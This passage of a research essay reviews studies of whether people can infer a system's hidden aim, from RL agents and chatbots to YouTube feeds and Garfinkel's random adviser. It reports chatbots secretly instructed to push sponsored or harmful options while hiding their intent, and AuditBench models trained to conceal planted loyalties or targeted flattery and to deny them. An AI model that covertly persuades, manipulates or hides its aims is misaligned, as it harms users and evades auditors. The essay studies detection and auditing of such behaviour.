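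ASQ-IT also limits testers to situations that someone has already recorded, so a tester could not have used it to move the coin in CoinRun if every recording had the coin at the end of the level. Asking for a particular ending can also mislead. One student asked for clips that ended in lane 1 to see whether the car would fail to get there. The experimenter had to explain that the system shows only clips that match the query, so the failures would never appear. A tester who always asks for clips ending in lane 1 could conclude that the car's goal is to reach that lane, even if it seldom goes there. Specifying only the start of the clip is a safer way to infer an agent's goal.

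### What people infer about an agent that is learning

The agents in these experiments had all finished learning, but Hilpert and colleagues showed people recordings of agents at different stages of training. In their first study, nine people watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and described what they thought was happening. One goal they inferred was to reach the exit "as safely as possible". The reward function contained nothing about safety. Falling into a hole ended the attempt without a reward, so the agent had a reason to avoid the holes, but only as a means of reaching the exit. The people who wrote that a robot's goal was to hold a suitcase similarly mistook a means for the goal.

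In the second study, 34 people watched a cleaning robot learn to find its way round a room and a robot arm learn to push a box of medicine across a table. They saw clips from early, middle and late in each robot's training. Their estimates of how much the robots had learned rose from clip to clip and followed the robots' real progress. They also noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and that the arm later overtook it.

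The goals people described also changed, although each robot's reward function stayed the same. Early on, some said a robot's goal was to learn about its surroundings, such as the layout of the room. By the last clips, hardly anyone said this. Someone who tests an agent early in its training may therefore mistake its lack of skill for evidence of a different goal.

People also described the robots as reasoning and planning. One wrote that the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants and was learning where the obstacles were in each. Hilpert and colleagues warn that observers may credit such agents with more deliberate strategy than they have. In the first study, the human-like figure on the screen and a question about the agent's "brain" may have encouraged such descriptions, but people still gave them in the second study, which used robots and more neutral questions.

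The results don't show how accurately people can infer a goal during learning, because the researchers had told the 34 participants what each robot was for and how its rewards worked. The participants also had no influence on what the robots learned. People had a more active part in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), where they gave feedback to an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava, and then reviewed updated versions of its behaviour. The researchers had trained six versions in advance, each with its own reward weights for the balls, the lava and the number of steps. Participants could assess the updates by comparing the new behaviour with what they wanted, without working out the agent's rewards.

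## Whether people detect a hidden aim in conversation

A chatbot is an easy black box to test because anyone can message it and read the replies. Several research teams have given a chatbot a hidden aim, usually as a written instruction that users couldn't see, and recorded how people interpreted the conversation. In these studies, purpose means the hidden aim, which stands in for a real deployer's aim, and the instruction is the ground truth. People choose their own messages, and the models behind the chatbots don't learn from them, although a chatbot can use what someone said earlier. In most of the studies, the researchers didn't ask people to find the aim. Someone who asks a chatbot for a book is thinking about the book, whereas Wason's students knew they had a rule to discover.

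### Noticing a sales pitch

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used a search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time. Each search by the chatbot returned five books, and the software randomly picked one of them to be sponsored. Only one group knew that the chatbot would promote some of the books.

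| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

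Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The detection score combines two questions. After choosing a book, people said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those products that really were sponsored. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%. Everyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. For a whole group, the score is therefore

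share who noticed × average accuracy of those who noticed.

When the chatbot persuaded openly, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and they were accurate 80.1% of the time, so about 17.9% of all people both noticed bias and were accurate. When it hid its intent, 14.6% noticed bias and were accurate 68.0% of the time, or about 9.9% of all people. This is close to the published 9.5%, which is an average across the five models.

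Most of the failure happened at the first question. If everyone who noticed the open persuasion had named only sponsored books, the score would have risen from 17.9% to only 22.3%. If everyone had noticed and been as accurate as those who did, it would have risen to 80.1%. That second figure is too high, because the people who noticed were probably more attentive or had met a cruder sales pitch. But even if the others had been only half as accurate, having everyone notice would have raised the score far more than perfect naming by those who did.

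People lose no marks for missing sponsored books, so naming a single one correctly earns a full score. Someone who saw nothing and someone who suspected the wrong books both score zero. The group with labels averaged only 35.1%, even though the labels showed which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people saw the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot. Some may also have thought that a chatbot that labels its advertisements isn't biased, in which case their zeros reflect what they meant by "bias".

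The experiment had no condition without promotion, so it can't show how often people would report bias in a chatbot that wasn't promoting anything. This matters because people can see purpose even in random answers. The published figures imply that about one person in ten reported bias when the system only changed the order of the books. Those people named the favoured books with 24.4% accuracy for the search engine and 37.6% for the chatbot, compared with about 20% for guessing. Accuracy was much higher when the system used persuasion, which suggests that most people who reported bias there had noticed real bias.

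The chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books differed visibly from its descriptions of other books. Under open persuasion, they were 67 words longer on average, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in them, and caveats and warnings were 55 points less common. When the chatbot hid its intent, the difference in length shrank to 29 words and the difference in caveats and warnings to 38 points.

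A shopper had to compare descriptions to notice any of this, since a single glowing description might just mean that the book was good. Because the sponsored products were chosen at random, the chatbot's recommendations showed no pattern, such as favouring one manufacturer. The only pattern was in how it described the products. A suspicious shopper could have asked it to make the case for a book it had just dismissed. Outside the experiment, shoppers could also look up reviews, which the researchers had asked participants not to do.

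### Suspicions that people volunteer

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recorded who brought up a chatbot's motives unprompted. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot for at least ten turns.

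A neutral chatbot had instructions to help. A manipulative one had instructions that awarded it 100 points for winning the user over to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third had the second chatbot's instructions and a list of established psychological tactics. The table shows how many people's feedback mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

| Type of decision | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with tactics |
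|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

These percentages probably understate how many people noticed, since someone can suspect a chatbot without writing it down. Unlike the book experiment, this study included a neutral chatbot for comparison, and hardly anyone accused it. The differences between the three chatbots are unlikely to be due to chance for purchases, but they easily could be for emotional problems. The emotional-problems part of the study therefore gives no good evidence that people could tell a manipulative chatbot from a neutral one.

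The list of tactics did not make the chatbot better at moving people to harmful options, but it may have made the chatbot's aim easier to detect. With the list, the chatbot used more urgency and more invented information for purchases than for emotional problems, where it relied more on making people feel good. Each group had only about 39 people, so the difference between 13.2% and 28.9% could be due to chance.

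A tester could not have told whether a chatbot had a hidden aim from the purchases its advice led to, because a chatbot without one can also give bad advice. People moved to a harmful purchase in about 60% of cases with either manipulative chatbot. With the neutral one, they did so in 28.3% of cases according to the paper's results section and 35.8% according to its abstract.

People's satisfaction with a chatbot is an equally poor guide to whether it has a hidden aim. Between 75.6% and 86.8% of people described the manipulative chatbots as helpful. For the neutral chatbot, the figure was 97.5% on purchases and 87.1% on emotional problems. In the book experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search engine, whether or not the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

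### Telling people what the chatbot is after

If people usually miss a hidden aim, one remedy is to disclose it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure among 1,500 UK adults. Each person talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy and had instructions to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Without a disclosure, people moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, they moved 13.1 points, a statistically equivalent shift. The label gave them little new information, since at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI.

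A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, and moved only 6.3 points. Afterwards, they also scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that someone had tried to persuade them. Everyone in the experiment had read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, but many evidently didn't draw the full conclusion from this. Knowing they were talking to a machine didn't help them work out what it was for.

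In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed disclosure on people who wanted advice on topics such as overwork or trusting companies with data. The chatbot tried to steer each person towards a harmful conclusion and never admitted it had an agenda. After its third reply, 238 of the 488 people saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, their screens tagged its manipulative replies, and they could click a tagged reply to see the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw these disclosures moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

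The disclosures were accurate because they came from a plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply. Detecting the same things from the conversation was much harder. Two of the researchers separately labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between a language model's labels and theirs was between 0.01 and 0.11. If people who know the list of possible tactics and aims often disagree about a reply, an ordinary user can't expect to identify the aim from a single reply.

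Even warned people seldom questioned the chatbot's motives. They did so in 4.6% of their 1,927 messages, for example by asking whether it was trying to manipulate them. They disputed its advice in 28.4% and showed no resistance in 40.5%. Smith and colleagues classified messages only from the warned group, so nobody knows how often the others questioned its motives. Warned people may have seen little need to ask, since they had already read about its motives on the screen and were unlikely to get an honest answer.

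Asking for the other side of the argument, as people did in 5.5% of messages, might be a better test of a chatbot's aim than asking about it directly. But this chatbot's instructions would have made its aim hard to detect either way. It had to back off when the user resisted, and it could not pursue the same aim in two consecutive replies or use any tactic more than three times. A user who tried perceptual control theory's test by pushing against this chatbot would have seen it back off, and might have concluded that it had no aim.

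Before revealing the aim, Smith and colleagues also asked every participant to write down what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve. A direct study of whether people can work out a system's purpose would use this question, and the answers could be scored against the known aim. However, the researchers kept the answers for exploratory analysis and do not report them.

The nearest substitute is a pair of ratings on seven-point scales. People who saw no disclosures gave an average of 4.30, slightly above the midpoint, to the statement that the advice was biased and pushed them towards one conclusion. They gave 5.02 to the statement that the chatbot had good intentions. Many of them seem to have sensed some pressure without inferring a bad motive. People who saw disclosures gave average ratings of 5.55 and 3.51, but they had been reading about the chatbot's aims during the conversation.

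How often people detect a hidden aim in experiments like these depends heavily on how subtle the experimenters make the chatbot. In 12 interviews before the main experiment, an earlier version was often so blatant that people recognised its aim without help. The researchers then made it subtler, partly because people had little reason to read disclosures about something they could already see.

Smith and colleagues adapted their chatbot from one used with 1,035 people in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). In that study, some chatbots had a harmful hidden aim, such as making a lonely user depend on them, and others had a hidden aim meant to do the user good. A tester who correctly senses hidden steering must therefore still work out what its aim is.

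Shen and colleagues also tried four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion in the conversations. The scores didn't track how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models that predicted the change directly did moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Detecting manipulative phrases is different from judging how strongly a chatbot is influencing someone, and neither is the same as identifying the chatbot's aim.

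### A month of unprompted tests

People do test chatbots without an experimenter asking them to, if they have enough time. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 people talk to a chatbot called Day over several weeks, for an average of about nine sessions and 168 messages each. Day presented itself as a human friend, although everyone knew from the start that it was an AI. It followed one of two undisclosed strategies at a time. It either dug into a subject and kept returning to it, or changed the subject often and was supposed to act bored. The researchers switched the strategy on fixed dates, and 18 of the 22 people experienced both.

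Half of the participants tested what Day could do. One checked whether it remembered earlier conversations. Another told it "I love you" to see whether it had human traits. A third made up a story about a Confederate president and Spider-Man, then went back to normal conversation to see whether Day would ask about it. A fourth tried to get it to make a mistake about the current year.

These were real interventions, some of them ingenious, but they tested Day's memory, its knowledge and whether it was human, so they could not have revealed its strategy. To test the strategy, someone could have tried to drop a subject in one session and stay on a subject in another. The version that dug into subjects would have resisted dropping one, and the version that simulated boredom would probably have changed the subject when the person tried to stay on it.

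A few people ran such a test by accident. When one tried to close a subject, Day objected, "Come on, that's it?" Another kept steering away from law school, and Day kept going back to it. Both saw evidence of the strategy but may not have recognised it, because a person who wasn't thinking about strategies could take Day's persistence for curiosity or stubbornness.

Before learning about the strategies, 11 of the 22 said that Day sometimes felt as if it "had its own agenda", mainly because it asked so many questions. They were right, and one person's complaint that it changed the subject "every 5 answers" describes the second strategy well. But people can sense an agenda without knowing what it is, and Yun and colleagues do not report how many could have described Day's strategy or goals. One person said afterwards that they'd had "no clue" it had goals for the conversations.

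In the final interview, people first reread their own conversations, then read extracts from other people's, and only then saw Day's strategy, its goals and the profile it had kept of them. The extracts often led them to wonder whether behaviour that had felt personal was really a fixed pattern. Chatbot users normally can't make this comparison because they see only their own conversations, so they can't easily separate a chatbot's habits from its reactions to them.

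The reveal changed how all 22 people saw their conversations, and 11 reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to adapt to them. One had thought it "learned I didn't want to go deeper", but that version of Day never went deeper with anyone. Another now called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". A third person didn't care, and said nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one.

Some of Day's adaptation was real. Before each session, a second model reread the whole conversation history, updated its profile of the person and set new goals. Someone who decided after the reveal that Day had only ever followed a script would therefore also have been wrong. Of the 22 participants, 16 still credited Day with responding to them after the reveal.

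### Investigators who know there is something to find

The shoppers and advice-seekers had no reason to suspect a hidden aim, and no one told Day's users to look for one. Deliberately investigating a system is a different task. The most systematic evidence about it comes from AuditBench, in which Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate altered language models.

Each of the 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some are aims, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, while others, such as flattery, are closer to habits. The researchers planted them by training the models on either sample conversations that displayed the behaviour or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. Before this second stage, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained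 on conversations on about 9%. The more effective of two methods for training them not to confess reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, so asking such a chatbot what its hidden behaviour is will rarely work.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. It was told that each model it investigated had a planted behaviour. It could send messages, hold long conversations and set the model's background instructions. It then submitted up to ten guesses, and another model counted the attempt as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools.

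Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the agent, using chat alone, succeeded about 37% of the time when they released AuditBench in March 2026, and their fuller paper gives 35.5%. The rate varied widely between models. The agent identified the model that defers to users in only 17 of 64 attempts, but the model with a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64. Flattery and self-promotion were also easy to find, because they appear in ordinary replies.

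The agent's success rate rose above 50% when a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts for it, ran them all and returned the inputs with their outputs. The rate was 51.6% when this tool started the reply of the model being tested, 53.2% when it had that model write the user's next message, and 58.0% when it had that model continue plain text outside any conversation. When the agent had to use the same techniques without the second model's help, it did no better than with chat alone.

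The gain therefore depended on running the techniques on many different inputs. Varying their inputs had helped Wason's successful students too. Ordinary users can do the same, but they can't always use the techniques, because many chat windows don't let people write the start of a reply or turn off the conversation format.

One of the hardest models to catch was trained to give Anthropic's researchers only enthusiastic, positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. An investigator could ask it about hundreds of subjects without detecting this behaviour, because it depends on who is asking, so tests need to vary the user as well as the subject. Even an investigator who guessed that the model flatters people would find no support for the guess through positive testing if every test came from the same anonymous user.

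The agent found this behaviour by having the model write messages as if it were the user. The model had learned from conversations with Anthropic staff, so it produced lines such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety". When the agent sent messages like that, the praise began. The agent had not thought of this input until the black box produced it.

A ready-made set of tests can also narrow a search. In another comparison, the agent could read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had produced from 106 standard scenarios. With these summaries, it identified the deferential model in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but the animal welfare model in 37, down from 60. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Many of the scenarios involved opportunities for sabotage, which had little to do with most of the planted behaviours.

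The agent often failed to identify the behaviour even when a tool's output contained enough information to do so, which the researchers checked separately. It sometimes used a productive tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. It also followed false leads, particularly with a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and its success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%. Sometimes it saw the planted behaviour but dismissed it as incidental, much as the children testing BigTrak had explained away results that didn't fit.

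The agent's success also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. On models that had learned it from documents, the agent with the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time after the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, and 82.6% after the stronger. On models that had learned it from sample conversations, the tools helped much less, and the benefit largely disappeared after the stronger training. Documents that describe a behaviour give a model sentences it can later repeat. A chatbot that picked up an aim from rewards might have no such sentences to repeat, so the higher success rates may not apply to it.

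These figures don't measure how well people would do. The basic chat tools match what a person has in a chat window, but Sheshadri and colleagues report no human baseline. Comparing the agent's 37% with the 17.9% in the book experiment would also be misleading, because the agent knew there was something to find, had ten guesses and did nothing but investigate, while the shoppers answered a question about bias only after they had finished.

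AuditBench also shares a weakness with the book experiment. Every model has a planted behaviour, so an investigator never has to decide that there is nothing to find. The models are public, so researchers could give people the same chat window and number of guesses, with some unaltered models mixed in. That would measure how often people find a hidden aim when they are looking for one, and how often they report one that isn't there.

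## Testing systems that learn from the tester

The chatbot Day updated its notes on each person between conversations, but the model behind it stayed the same. When a system learns from its tester, every input changes it, so a repeated question tests a changed system. The tester's habits also begin to show up in the outputs, and the tester may change too. One early machine of this kind had so little memory that we can follow everything it learned.

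Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, described the machine in 1953 in a memo called "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". It plays a form of matching pennies. On each turn, it secretly guesses whether the player will push a lever left or right. A correct guess earns the machine a point, and a wrong one earns the player a point. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes Shannon's rule, which has four steps:

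1. Look at the last two turns. Note whether the player won the first, whether they then repeated or changed their move, and whether they won the second. This gives eight possible situations.
2. Look up what the player did the last two times this situation came up.
3. If they repeated their move both times, or changed it both times, guess that they will do so again.
4. Otherwise, guess at random.

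Two remembered responses for each of eight situations take up 16 bits. Suppose a player always repeats a winning move and changes a losing one:

| Turn | Situation | Responses on record | Machine's guess | Player's move | Point to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | none | right (random) | left | player |
| 2 | none yet | none | left (random) | left | machine |
| 3 | won, repeated, lost | none | left (random) | right | player |
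| 4 | lost, changed, won | none | right (random) | right | machine |
| 5 | won, repeated, lost | changed | right (random) | left | player |
| 6 | lost, changed, won | repeated | left (random) | left | machine |
| 7 | won, repeated, lost | changed, changed | right | right | machine |
| 8 | lost, changed, lost | none | right (random) | left | player |
| 9 | lost, changed, won | repeated, repeated | left | left | machine |
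| 10 | won, repeated, lost | changed, changed | right | right | machine |

The machine guesses at random for the first six turns and wins three of them. From turn 7 it uses its record three times and is right each time. The player sees only that the machine has won 6–4, and random guessing would do at least that well 38% of the time. After a longer losing run, the player could reasonably conclude that the guesses depend on their own moves.

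Because the machine learns its guesses from the player, a player who wrote down its habits would mostly be describing their own. Someone who changed after winning and repeated after losing would teach it the opposite guesses from someone who repeated after winning and changed after losing. Against someone who moved at random, the machine would win about half the time and might seem to have no aim. *Electronic mind reader* (2009), a blog post about the memo, reports that its author beat an online version for a while, then fed it random numbers and got a score closer to 50%.

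The best way to beat the machine is also a good test of how it works. According to the post, the player should respond to a situation in the same way twice and then do the opposite, which the machine is certain to guess wrong. The two latest responses on record now differ, so the machine's next guess in that situation is random, and the player can use that turn to set up another sure win. Half of the player's turns are therefore sure wins and half are coin tosses, which gives three wins for every loss. The player has to keep track of all eight situations in their head. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) reports that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat the machine.

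Even a player who had worked out the whole rule could not tell from the guesses why the machine makes them, because a machine built to agree with people would guess the same way as one built to beat them. Only the scoring shows that a match counts against the player.

When both sides learn, a short test can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Shannon's machine was a simplified version of one by his colleague David Hagelbarger, and the two machines once played several thousand games against each other. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) recreated the contest in software. Shannon's machine won all ten games of 200 turns, but Hagelbarger's was ahead in three of them after 50 turns.

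### What Facebook users made of their feed

Recommendation feeds learn from clicks, likes and watch time, so their users supply inputs all day, mostly without thinking of them as tests. In studies of feeds, people choose inputs to a real system that learns, unlike in most of the earlier experiments. However, none of these studies asked people to name the feed's purpose, meaning its owner's aim, and then scored the answers.

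For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five of them didn't know that the News Feed left anything out. They thought they missed friends' posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

The researchers could check this belief against the real system. Their program, FeedVis, collected everything a person's friends had posted over a week or less and showed it beside what had appeared in the person's feed. Some people had assumed a friend never posted or had left Facebook. Others thought a friend was hiding posts from them because the two weren't close. They had noticed a real pattern in the outputs but explained it by their friends' intentions, because they didn't know there was a filter.

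Of the 15 people who did know, 12 had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others. Most had noticed that visiting a friend's page, or liking and commenting on their posts, often brought more posts from that friend. All 15 had used settings to adjust their feed, and they visited Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the others. How long people had been members made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to engage actively with a feed to discover the filter. But people who already know about a filter have more reason to adjust it, and 19 of the 25 who didn't know had changed their settings too.

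FeedVis could show that a filter existed and whose posts it had hidden, but not why, so people couldn't use it to check their theories about the filter's rule. People can act on such theories even when they are wrong. Eslami and colleagues describe earlier research in which some users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures. The pictures actually appeared so often because they were popular with other users.

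Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email, and 21 said they had begun trying to control what they saw. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends. Some liked posts they would otherwise have ignored, to keep a friend in their feed, while others liked fewer posts. These changes make the feed harder to interpret. If someone likes a friend's dull posts to see more of that friend, and more of the friend's posts appear, the result supports the theory that likes matter, but it doesn't show whether the feed is meant to give people what they enjoy, because this person's likes no longer match their tastes.

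### Acting for an algorithm

On a real platform, recommendations change along with people's behaviour, which makes it hard to measure how much people change their behaviour for the algorithm. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using a purpose-built music player that chose songs at random, whatever the listener did. The study recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657.

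Half of the participants were told that the music player was learning their taste and would recommend music to them at the end. The other half were told that it was learning what people in general like. Everyone listened for five minutes as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before they listened for another five minutes, a third read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The rest were given no new information.

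People who had read about likes rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 for people who had read about listening time. The listening-time group also rated about three fewer songs than people who had read neither message, although their message didn't mention ratings. They seem to have started out believing that ratings matter, then dropped that belief. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more within the first five seconds.

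Cen and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people act strategically to shape what they will get later. But if people changed their ratings to improve their own recommendations, the message about likes should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it did. Some people may have just been giving the algorithm the ratings they thought it needed to learn. Either way, people's ratings depended on what they believed about the algorithm as well as on the songs, which makes the ratings harder to interpret.

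Many people say they do this outside the laboratory. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another said they liked and disliked YouTube videos misleadingly, and left the room while some played, to be "purposefully unpredictable". About 47% of the written answers described clear strategies of this kind, but that figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions and its totals varied widely. Cen and colleagues also cite interview research in which TikTok users showed awareness of how the app's algorithm behaves.

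### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

YouTube gives users several ways to reject a recommendation. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky tested them for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* explains that the extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button secretly sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the person's watch history. The button did nothing in the fifth group, and the sixth group had no button.

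The study ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 people, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. A later recommendation counted as bad if it resembled a video the person had rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos for similarity, and a model trained on their judgments rated the rest. The most effective option, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with the button that did nothing.

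These people went on using YouTube normally. Someone who rejected a video about a medical emergency might have watched another the next day, and YouTube could learn from both. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) removed this complication in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* by using scripts instead of people. In August 2022, each script logged into its own account and watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. It then used a single method 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. The researchers measured the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations before and after. They also surveyed 300 American adults and asked those who had used a button against unwanted videos to rate how well it worked.

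| Signal | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in topic's share of homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
| Dislike a recommended video | 12% | 30% | 2.52 (any dislike) |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |

"Not interested" was the least effective method in Mozilla's test and the most effective in the scripted one. These results may be compatible. The scripts pressed the button whenever the topic appeared on the homepage and watched nothing in between, so YouTube received a consistent signal. Removing videos from the history worked well for the scripts partly because 40 deletions erased nearly everything they had watched. The two studies also measured different things, since Mozilla recorded recommendations in the sidebar beside videos as well as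 on the homepage. Liu and colleagues found that no method significantly changed the sidebar.

The users' ratings put the top two signals in the same order as Mozilla's test, although only 48 to 122 people rated each signal. Ordinary users also send YouTube mixed messages, so Mozilla's figures may be closer to what they experience. A user could correctly conclude that "Not interested" does little on their own account, yet underestimate what the button can do.

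YouTube disputed the standard Mozilla used. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that YouTube's controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. If so, the company meant to keep some of the recommendations that Mozilla counted as failures. Liu and colleagues warn that YouTube often changes its design, so neither set of percentages necessarily describes the feed today.

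### Fresh accounts, frozen copies, pairs and resets

A fresh account removes the effects of what the tester did before the test, but it can still start with recommendations on the topic being tested. Before the scripts had watched anything, between 2% and 11% of their homepage recommendations were on the topic they were about to watch. The system also starts learning from the first click, so a fresh account doesn't prevent changes during the test.

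Freezing a copy of the system lets a tester repeat a test without the system learning from it. Suppose the player of Shannon's machine could save it after turn 6 and replay turn 7 as often as they liked. The machine would guess "right" every time. A copy saved after turn 7 would guess "left" on about half of the replays of turn 8 and "right" on the rest. The player would then know that the guess on turn 7 came from the machine's record and the guess on turn 8 was random. They couldn't learn this from a single game, because each turn happens only once. But the tester can't learn how the system learns from a frozen copy unless they let it keep running. The owner of a feed could save such copies, but an outsider with an ordinary account can't.

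Outsiders can instead use paired accounts, which have the same history until the tester changes one thing. This separates the effect of that change from anything else that happens to the feed in the meantime. The approach resembles the solution to Moore's machine, where a tester presses a different button on each of two identical copies. Liu and colleagues gave accounts matching lists of videos, ran all the accounts for a topic at the same time and varied only the method of removing the topic from the feed. One set of accounts only refreshed the homepage in the second stage. The topic's share rose by 32% on average for these accounts, though the rise could easily have been due to chance. Without this comparison, a tester might have assumed the share would stay level. Two accounts can also differ by chance, so the researchers ran five for each combination of topic and method.

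Resets are meant to keep one test from affecting the next. After each run, the scripts cleared the account's whole activity record, including their clicks on the buttons. A tester who resets an account can try the same inputs in a different order to see whether the order matters. But the company may keep some of what it learned from the visible history after that history is cleared. Comparing a reset account with a new one would help to check this. Other people's behaviour may also have changed the recommender between tests.

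Even with these remedies, a person who has seen one session brings new guesses and habits to the next, and may unknowingly give the system cues. A script suits this kind of audit because it can follow the same instructions every time, but its results don't show what a person would have concluded.

### What a feed responds to and what its owner wants

In 2022, YouTube's homepage responded to the subject matter of the videos the scripted accounts watched, as well as to the particular channels. After the accounts watched left-wing videos, 26% of their homepage recommendations came from left-wing channels they had never watched, and only 2% from ones they had. "Don't recommend channel" had a much narrower effect. It almost completely removed the channels the accounts had rejected, but between 16% and 24% of recommendations still came from other channels on the same topic.

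This evidence doesn't show what YouTube was trying to achieve. A company might build a homepage that behaves like this to make people watch for longer, to satisfy them, or to reduce complaints. A tester could try to separate these aims, as moving the coin separated two goals in CoinRun. One set of accounts could watch certain videos to the end and then dislike them, while a matched set watched the same videos without disliking them. If both sets then received equally many similar videos, watch time would seem to count for more than dislikes.

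Even that would show only how the feed responds. The owner might care about watch time for its own sake, or might have found that it predicts satisfaction better than the dislike button does. YouTube's remark about echo chambers does concern its aims, but it is the company's own account, not something a tester worked out from the recommendations. OpenAI's staff had to look at the training rewards to explain the goblins in its chatbots' answers, and people testing a feed from outside cannot see such rewards.

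## Experiments in which people saw purpose that was absent

A feed such as YouTube's has an owner with aims, even if outsiders can't work them out. In some other experiments, people reported a purpose that the researchers knew was absent, because they had designed the experiments that way. Purpose here means the goal a system actually pursues. The systems were cardboard shapes, marbles, gadgets and an adviser reading from a prepared list. None was a trained system that learned from its tester.

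### An adviser with random answers

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel gave ten undergraduates an adviser whose answers had nothing to do with their questions. The experiment is best known from his 1967 book *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. His earlier account, *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)*, was published in 2019 and includes transcripts of two sessions.

The students believed that a psychiatry department was looking for new ways to give people advice. Each described a serious personal problem, then asked a "student counsellor" in the next room at least ten yes-or-no questions over an intercom. After each answer, the student unplugged the line and recorded their thoughts on tape. The counsellor was an experimenter, who read out a series of yes and no answers that Garfinkel had fixed in advance with a table of random numbers. Students who asked the same number of questions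 got the same series.

In one transcript, a Jewish student asks about dating a gentile girl when his father seems to disapprove. In the other, a physics student with poor grades asks about his degree. The first asked ten questions and the second asked 12, but their first nine answers were identical:

| Answer | The first student's question | The second student's question |
|---|---|---|
| No | Should I go on dating her? | Should I change my major? |
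| Yes | Should I discuss it further with my father? | Can I get a physics degree if I have to take nuclear physics? |
| Yes | If he agrees but doesn't seem to mean it, should I still date her? | Can I improve my study habits? |
| Yes | Should my mother find out what he really thinks? | Do I have enough incentive to get the degree? |
| No | Should I tell her about the problem at home? | Can I study successfully at home? |
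| No | If we plan to marry, should I ask her to convert? | Should I study at school every evening? |
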